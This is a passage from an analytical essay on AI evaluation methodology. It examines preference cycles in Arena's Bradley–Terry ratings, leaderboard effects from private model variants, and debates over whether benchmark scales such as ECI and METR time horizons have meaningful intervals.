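A majority of voters can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

Each model wins half of its contests, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. The true gap in every pair is 120 points. More votes would narrow the error bars without correcting the prediction.

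Several conditions rule out such cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter, because the gap in logits between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the weak condition requires A to beat C more than 50% of the time, the strong condition at least 70%, and the Bradley–Terry model about 78%. A ranking needs only the weak condition, but a conversion needs the gaps to add up because it uses their size.

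When preferences form a cycle, the ratings also depend on how often voters compare each pair. If they compare A with B 800 times but each of them with C only 100 times, the fitted ratings put A 98 points ahead of B and 49 points ahead of C, although C beats A two times in three. Arena weights votes to offset uneven pairing. In this example, weighting each pair equally would make the three ratings equal again, but the predictions would still be wrong.

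### How many cycles are noise

A judge who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so some cycles will appear in any set of votes. If the models have a clear order and the judge gets each pair wrong with probability q, the chance of a cycle is q(1 − q). If 20% of votes are random, half of those are wrong on average, so q is 10% and the chance of a cycle is 9%.

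Xu and colleagues found cycles in 21 to 23% of cases when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged three models' answers to the same instruction, which is hardly better than tossing coins. With GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was about 4% when the three models were far apart in quality and 8% when they were close. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all the instructions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, as we would expect if most of the individual cycles were noise. Both judges are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

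*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) checked these conditions on several sets of Arena votes. Votes on five text models and votes on search models met the weak condition but not the strong one. Votes on image generators and on models that interpret images met neither. In every set, one model still beat all the others, so the cycles affected only the models below it.

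The cycle among image generators is probably noise. The published win rates cover eight anonymous models, of which B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% of the time, and C beats B 51% of the time. Distinguishing 52% from an even split takes about 2,400 votes on a pair, and distinguishing 51% takes about 9,600. These three models and a fourth, E, all have win rates within two percentage points of 50% against one another. Four equal models form four groups of three, which would produce one cycle on average by chance, the same number found among these four.

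The same paper found a cycle among three early chatbots in an older set of Arena votes, but this is weak evidence because the paper required only one vote for each pair of models. Failures of the strong condition are also weak evidence unless a statistical test supports them. If C and D are equally good, A's true win rates against them may be identical, and a little noise in the votes will then make the measured rates break the condition.

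Better tests are becoming available. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests for cyclical preferences that detect much weaker departures than the classical Kendall–Smith test. They found substantial cycles in real data that earlier analyses had missed. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) tests the weak condition specifically. Anyone can apply such tests to the votes that Arena releases.

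### Adding a cyclic part to the ratings

If cycles are real, a statistical model can include them. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) defines the intransitivity of a pair as the difference, in logits, between its true win rate and the Bradley–Terry prediction. This requires estimating a separate number for every pair, which is a lot when there are hundreds of AI models.

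Multidimensional Elo needs fewer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which splits preferences over language models' answers into an overall ranking and a cyclic part, traces this approach to work by David Balduzzi and colleagues. Besides a rating θ, each model gets two coordinates, u and v:

logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + (u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B)

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the term in brackets, as it should. Three models with equal ratings, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.89, reproduce the example in which each model beats the next one two-thirds of the time. More pairs of coordinates allow more complicated cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) takes a related approach and assumes that a few underlying patterns can describe the whole table of win rates.

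For three models, the cyclic part can be calculated by hand as the average of the logits of A against B, B against C and C against A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average is zero. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it is 0.69 logits, or 120 Elo points. For the three image generators, it is 0.07 logits, or 12 points, even if we take the published win rates at face value.

A cycle of that size would have little effect on converting a 200-point gap, but it would ruin the conversion of a 10-point gap. Adding the extra coordinates can't worsen the fit to the existing votes, so the fair test is whether they improve predictions of votes left out of the fit.

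### Private variants and uneven sampling

Companies can test several versions of a model on Arena before release and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, so this practice inflates ratings.

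The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and argued that fresh votes after release would remove it.

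A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical variants. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical variants is on average about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high, so a gain of 50 or 100 points requires real differences between the variants.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, a difference well within the error bars. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Their intervals also overlap, but the difference is probably real because it is about 2.2 times its standard error. LMArena doesn't object to companies using the leaderboard to find their best version. This is a problem for conversion, though, because a version chosen for its appeal to voters may be no better at graded tasks,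 and collecting new votes removes the luck from its score but not the effect of that choice.

For example, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena later tested the publicly released version separately.

Training on Arena's data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, then used an AI judge to compare each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena requests. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, a gain of 204 Elo points. At 101 points per doubling, that gain would imply a time horizon four times as long. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly,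 from 66.5% to 65.9%. The experiment involved no human voters, as LMArena points out, so it can't show how much training would raise a rating on the live leaderboard. It does show that a large gain in preference can come without any gain on a graded test.

Companies also receive different amounts of data. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest share for any model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this imbalance would only make the less-tested models' ratings noisier. But it can also bias them when preferences form cycles or the mix of requests changes.

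Singh and colleagues found that the share of requests in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, and that 205 of 243 public models had effectively stopped appearing. They simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of request, and gradually made the second kind more common. Removing one model halfway through changed both its own final rank and the order of the other models. Reweighting can't fully correct this, because nobody voted on how the retired model handled the newer requests.

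Arena has since addressed some of these complaints. It keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has also marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several variants and publish only one.

### Contests with an objective result

The rules of chess determine who wins, whether or not spectators can judge the moves. So chess programs could keep gaining rating points long after people could no longer follow their play. Models compared on graded tasks can do the same, as long as the grading is correct.

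The Bradley–Terry model may not fit even when results are objective. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested it on eight sets of results from real games. It added a second score, calculated from a separate part of the data, to each prediction. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, this score could not have improved the predictions, but it did in all eight sets. With enough games, the test would reject the model over even a tiny departure, so this result alone doesn't show how wrong the ratings are. The paper also found that players' skill changed over time, which is less of a concern for AI models with fixed weights.

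Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, falls between votes and grading. It ranks AI models by what happens in real working sessions, including whether users download the files, how often they ask for corrections and how often commands fail. These signals are closer to task success than votes are, but they still involve judgement. For example, an AI model decides which failed commands were the agent's fault. In September and October 2026, Arena changed how it calculates two of the signals, so converting a gain measured across those dates requires scores recalculated under the new method.

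### Checks before converting a rating

The first check is which unit the scores use. Arena has described its scores as the fitted coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1000. If those coefficients are natural logits, a 100-point gap predicts a win rate of 56%, whereas on the usual Elo scale it predicts 64%. Comparing the rating gap between two models that have met thousands of times with their actual win rate shows which scale applies, provided ties and style adjustments are treated the same way in both numbers.

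The votes should then be recent, cast after both models were released, and cover the same mix of requests for each. If weighting all pairs equally changes the gap by more than its error bars, or if adding a cyclic term improves predictions of held-out votes, the gap depends on the choice of opponents. Estimating r from repeated votes on the same answers makes it possible to correct for random voting, but the correction becomes unstable near the ceiling. With 20% random votes, observed win rates of 85% and 89% correct to 94% and 99%, which increases the difference between them from 62 Elo points to about 290.

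Another check is to compare the rating gap between two models on general requests with their gap on expert requests. If, for many pairs, the same model leads on both and the expert gap is larger by a similar factor, easy requests are probably compressing the scale, and the expert ratings are the better input. If models with equal general ratings are far apart on expert requests, as Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were, votes on general requests can't serve as a measure of ability on hard tasks.

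The decisive check is to compare rating gaps with differences in graded results for models that have both. If a single constant could convert one into the other, their ratio would be roughly the same for every pair of models. The ratio differs too much between the two pairs of text models compared earlier. Until a larger set of models shows a steadier ratio, gains on Arena's text leaderboard should not be converted into time horizons.

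## Deciding whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 1.30 doublings longer than Claude Opus 4.5's, which converts to 131 Elo points against METR's tasks. Even if both figures are right, they may not show how much more capable the newer model is. Showing that would require a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in capability, and Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has one.

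### The link function sets the spacing

A logistic link function treats a rise in score from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, because each is about one logit. Another link function would space the same scores differently.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by ten percentage points a year. The table shows the ability each score implies under the logistic curve and under a straight line that has the same slope at 50% and stops at 0% and 100%.

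| Year | Best score | Ability, logistic curve | Gain | Ability, straight line | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.81 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

With the logistic curve, progress doubles in speed over the period. With the straight line, it is perfectly steady.

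The benchmark scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) don't clearly favor either curve. Ho and colleagues fitted each curve to many benchmarks at once and got an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. The similar fit isn't surprising, since mixing easy and hard questions makes a benchmark's overall score rise almost in a straight line anyway. Results on individual questions would be a stricter test, especially at very high and very low success rates. Lewis points out that chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic curve because the logistic better predicted how often weak players beat strong ones.

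Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between AI models' ECI scores and their rank order, so most reasonable curves would give a similar picture and differ mostly in fine detail. But a high correlation doesn't make the intervals between scores right. If a company made the same progress through a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would climb by a hundred places instead of one.

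### When each benchmark has its own curve

The ECI also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts this, and without it the spacing disappears altogether. Let each benchmark b have its own rising curve F_b:

P = F_b(θ)

Now relabel every ability θ as φ = e^θ, and redraw each curve to match:

P = F_b(ln φ)

All the predictions stay the same, but three AI models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 now have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so two equal gaps have become gaps of 1.7 and 4.7. Any other increasing function would also leave the predictions unchanged, so the data determine only the order of the models. Fits of this kind are called Mokken scaling. The point is an old one in psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces it to a 1975 paper by Lord.

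### The case for real intervals

Under the Rasch model, one more unit of ability adds one logit on every question, easy or hard. Some theorists hold that this makes ability a true interval scale. Perline, Wright and Wainer begin *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* by comparing ability with weight. If you press two lumps of clay together, the new lump's weight is the sum of theirs, so adding weights has a physical meaning. Nobody can combine two abilities this way, so psychologists used to conclude that they could only rank abilities.

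In 1964 Luce and Tukey proposed a way to establish an interval scale, called additive conjoint measurement. It can be applied to a table of success rates with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question. If some increasing function turns every entry into a number for its row plus a number for its column, and some technical conditions hold, then those numbers are on an interval scale, where only the unit and the zero point are a matter of choice.

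This is a real test because a table can fail it:

| AI model | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 65% | 80% |

The models rank in the same order on every task. A does better on the medium task than B does on the hard one (40% against 35%), and B does better on the easy task than C does on the medium one (70% against 65%). If each entry were the sum of a model's ability and a task's easiness, we could add these two inequalities and cancel B's ability and the medium task's easiness. A would then do better on the easy task than C does on the hard one. But A does worse (50% against 60%), so no rescaling of the percentages that preserves their order can make this table additive. The table violates a condition that theorists call double cancellation.

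Perline and colleagues applied these ideas to the records of 490 released prisoners, scored on nine yes-or-no items such as past employment. A program that could use any increasing function spaced the prisoners' scores almost exactly as the Rasch model did (correlation 0.997). However, the comparison involved only eight score groups, and two different spacings of eight ordered groups often correlate strongly. Six of the nine items also failed a check of whether their difficulty was the same for high and low scorers.

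AI models are better subjects for such tests than people because a model can attempt the same question many times, starting afresh each time. Psychologists have to pool people with similar scores, because a person can't repeat a question as if it were new.

### Michell's objection

Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that psychometricians assume, without testing it, that abilities are quantities, when they may only have an order. In Michell's view, a model's good fit to test data is weak evidence for this assumption, because test designers throw out the questions that fit badly.

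Michell also finds it paradoxical that removing all chance from test results, which ought to improve measurement, would eliminate the intervals on the scale. Each person would solve every question up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and success rates of 0% and 100% show only who is ahead, not by how much. Michell is suspicious of distances that exist only when the observations are noisy.

METR's data are partly like this, since repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases. The spacing of AI models' horizons therefore comes largely from differences between tasks. As a possible answer to the paradox, Lewis suggests that a 70% success rate contains more information than a bare pass, so losing the intervals may only mean losing information. This works if the variation reflects ability rather than noise.

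Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied to an earlier version of Michell's argument. They accepted that nobody can test the assumption of quantity alone, because fitting a model also assumes a particular curve and, usually, a single ability. But they argued that researchers can test these assumptions together and often reject them. They considered joint testing normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They added that the Rasch model is a probabilistic form of the additive measurement that Michell recommends. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answered that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models.

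For AI benchmarks, Michell has the stronger argument so far. The logistic curve and the clipped line both passed the kind of joint test Borsboom and Mellenbergh have in mind, yet they space the same scores differently. Checking double cancellation on repeated runs would be more informative than another comparison of overall fit.

Even a perfect result would show only that equal steps on the scale are equal changes in the log-odds of answering these questions correctly. Lewis's view is that the scale measures this well, but that it is the wrong thing to measure. Doubling someone's odds of answering a set of mathematics questions correctly doesn't mean they are twice as good at mathematics.

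### Steady ability or exploding horizons

The best models' ECI scores rise in a fairly straight line, while their time horizons in hours rise faster and faster. Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point gain on its index is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about need not increase in proportion to it. Lewis regards the charts of ECI scores and time horizons as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

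METR's equation supports this, because ability rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, as it does with the logarithm of the odds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the same ambiguity in chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Additive measurement can't settle whether equal steps in logits or equal steps in odds are equal gains in capability, because values that add in logits multiply when expressed as odds.

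The two readings give very different sizes for particular gains. Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Lewis puts it at about 30 times when measured in hours. Many people thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was the smaller one.

Lewis uses Claude Opus 4.6 to show a problem with treating equal increases in hours as equal gains in capability. Its horizon is 719 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's is 293, a gain of 426 minutes. By that measure, one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this may be an unfair example, since Claude Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. With Barry's shared slope, the horizon is only about 500 minutes, and the gain no longer exceeds 293. But the problem doesn't depend on one model. If horizons double every 3.6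 months, the gain in the latest 3.6 months is always larger than all earlier gains combined.

The update looks much more ordinary when counted in doublings. It is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, with its two-second time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5. This is a good reason not to equate capability with hours, but it doesn't prove that doublings are equal steps.

### Is human time exponential in difficulty?

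Lewis proposes that the exponential comes from the people who set the times:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − the person's ability)

In suitable units, a task one step harder takes ten times as long, so an AI model whose ability rose steadily would have an exponentially growing time horizon. Lewis gives the example of a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics, which would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks but a doctoral student far less time. Few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

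Research on how long people take to answer test questions offers some support. Van der Linden's *A lognormal model for response times on test items* gives each person a speed and each question a time intensity, and the logarithm of the response time depends on the difference between them. In this model, a person who is typically twice as fast as another on one question is typically twice as fast on all of them. *LNIRT* (2021) lists three earlier studies in which a lognormal distribution fitted response times well.

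However, a task can take a long time without being difficult, such as adding up a long column of figures. Lewis merges time intensity and difficulty because they tend to go together, so this research shows that times vary by multiples, but not that they grow exponentially with difficulty.

Difficulties estimated from AI results are more direct evidence. Apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, they rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. *CurveShift* (2026) cites a finding of this kind to justify using that logarithm as a difficulty scale. But the estimates assume a logistic curve. On an odds scale, the same difficulties would rise as a power of human time, and the relationship would not be exponential.

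### Paying by the hour

The opposing argument is that employers pay for time. A two-day job costs twice as much as a one-day job, so an AI model that can do jobs twice as long might be twice as useful, regardless of how difficulty relates to length. Lewis takes this argument seriously and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress.

Hours are the right unit for deciding which jobs to delegate, but a model's usefulness need not be proportional to its time horizon in hours. The value of a longer horizon depends on the mix of work. Suppose an office's paid hours are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over tasks from one minute to a working month of 167 hours, and an AI model can do everything up to its horizon and nothing beyond. That range covers 13.3 doublings, so each doubling adds 7.5% of the paid hours, whether it goes from 4 minutes to 8 or from 4 hours to 8.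 If the office did only month-long projects, the model would be useless until its horizon reached a month.

The evidence from real work is also mixed. Lewis notes that time horizons grew from about one hour to five hours in 2025 and 2026, while in METR's studies the estimated effect of AI on software engineers' productivity ranges from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

### Statements that survive any stretching

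If we are certain only of the order of abilities, a statement is safe only if it stays true when we replace every ability θ with g(θ), for any increasing function g.

| Statement | Survives? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is more able than Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks | Yes | g preserves order |
| Claude models passed an eight-hour horizon between November 2025 and February 2026 | Yes | Ability and difficulty still cross on the same date |
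| Claude Opus 4.6 should succeed on 58% of eight-hour tasks | Yes | The redrawn curve gives the same probability |
| Claude Opus 4.6 is twice as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 | No | g changes ratios |
| Progress in capability is accelerating | No | g can bend a straight line either way |

It is also safe to say that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, because that is a statement about hours, but it is not safe to say the same of capability.

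The date when models cross a threshold is unaffected by the choice of scale only if they have already crossed it. Forecasts usually extend a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 came about three months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was 426 minutes longer, a gain of 1.3 doublings. Adding 426 minutes every three months would take another year to reach a 40-hour horizon, while repeating the 1.3 doublings would take four months. METR extends the trend in the logarithm of the time horizon because it has been fairly straight in the past, which is a sound reason whether or not doublings are equal gains in capability.

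A quantity that becomes infinite on one scale may be either infinite or finite on another. Ord points out that if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But a system's average time between failures can become infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, which is a finite value. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar, so an infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence.

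In practice, most people would not require a statement to hold under every possible stretching of the scale. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250, and that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger. Almost everyone would agree that AI models improved more from GPT-2 to GPT-5 than from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, even though the time horizon rose by about 137 minutes in the first case and 426 minutes in the second.
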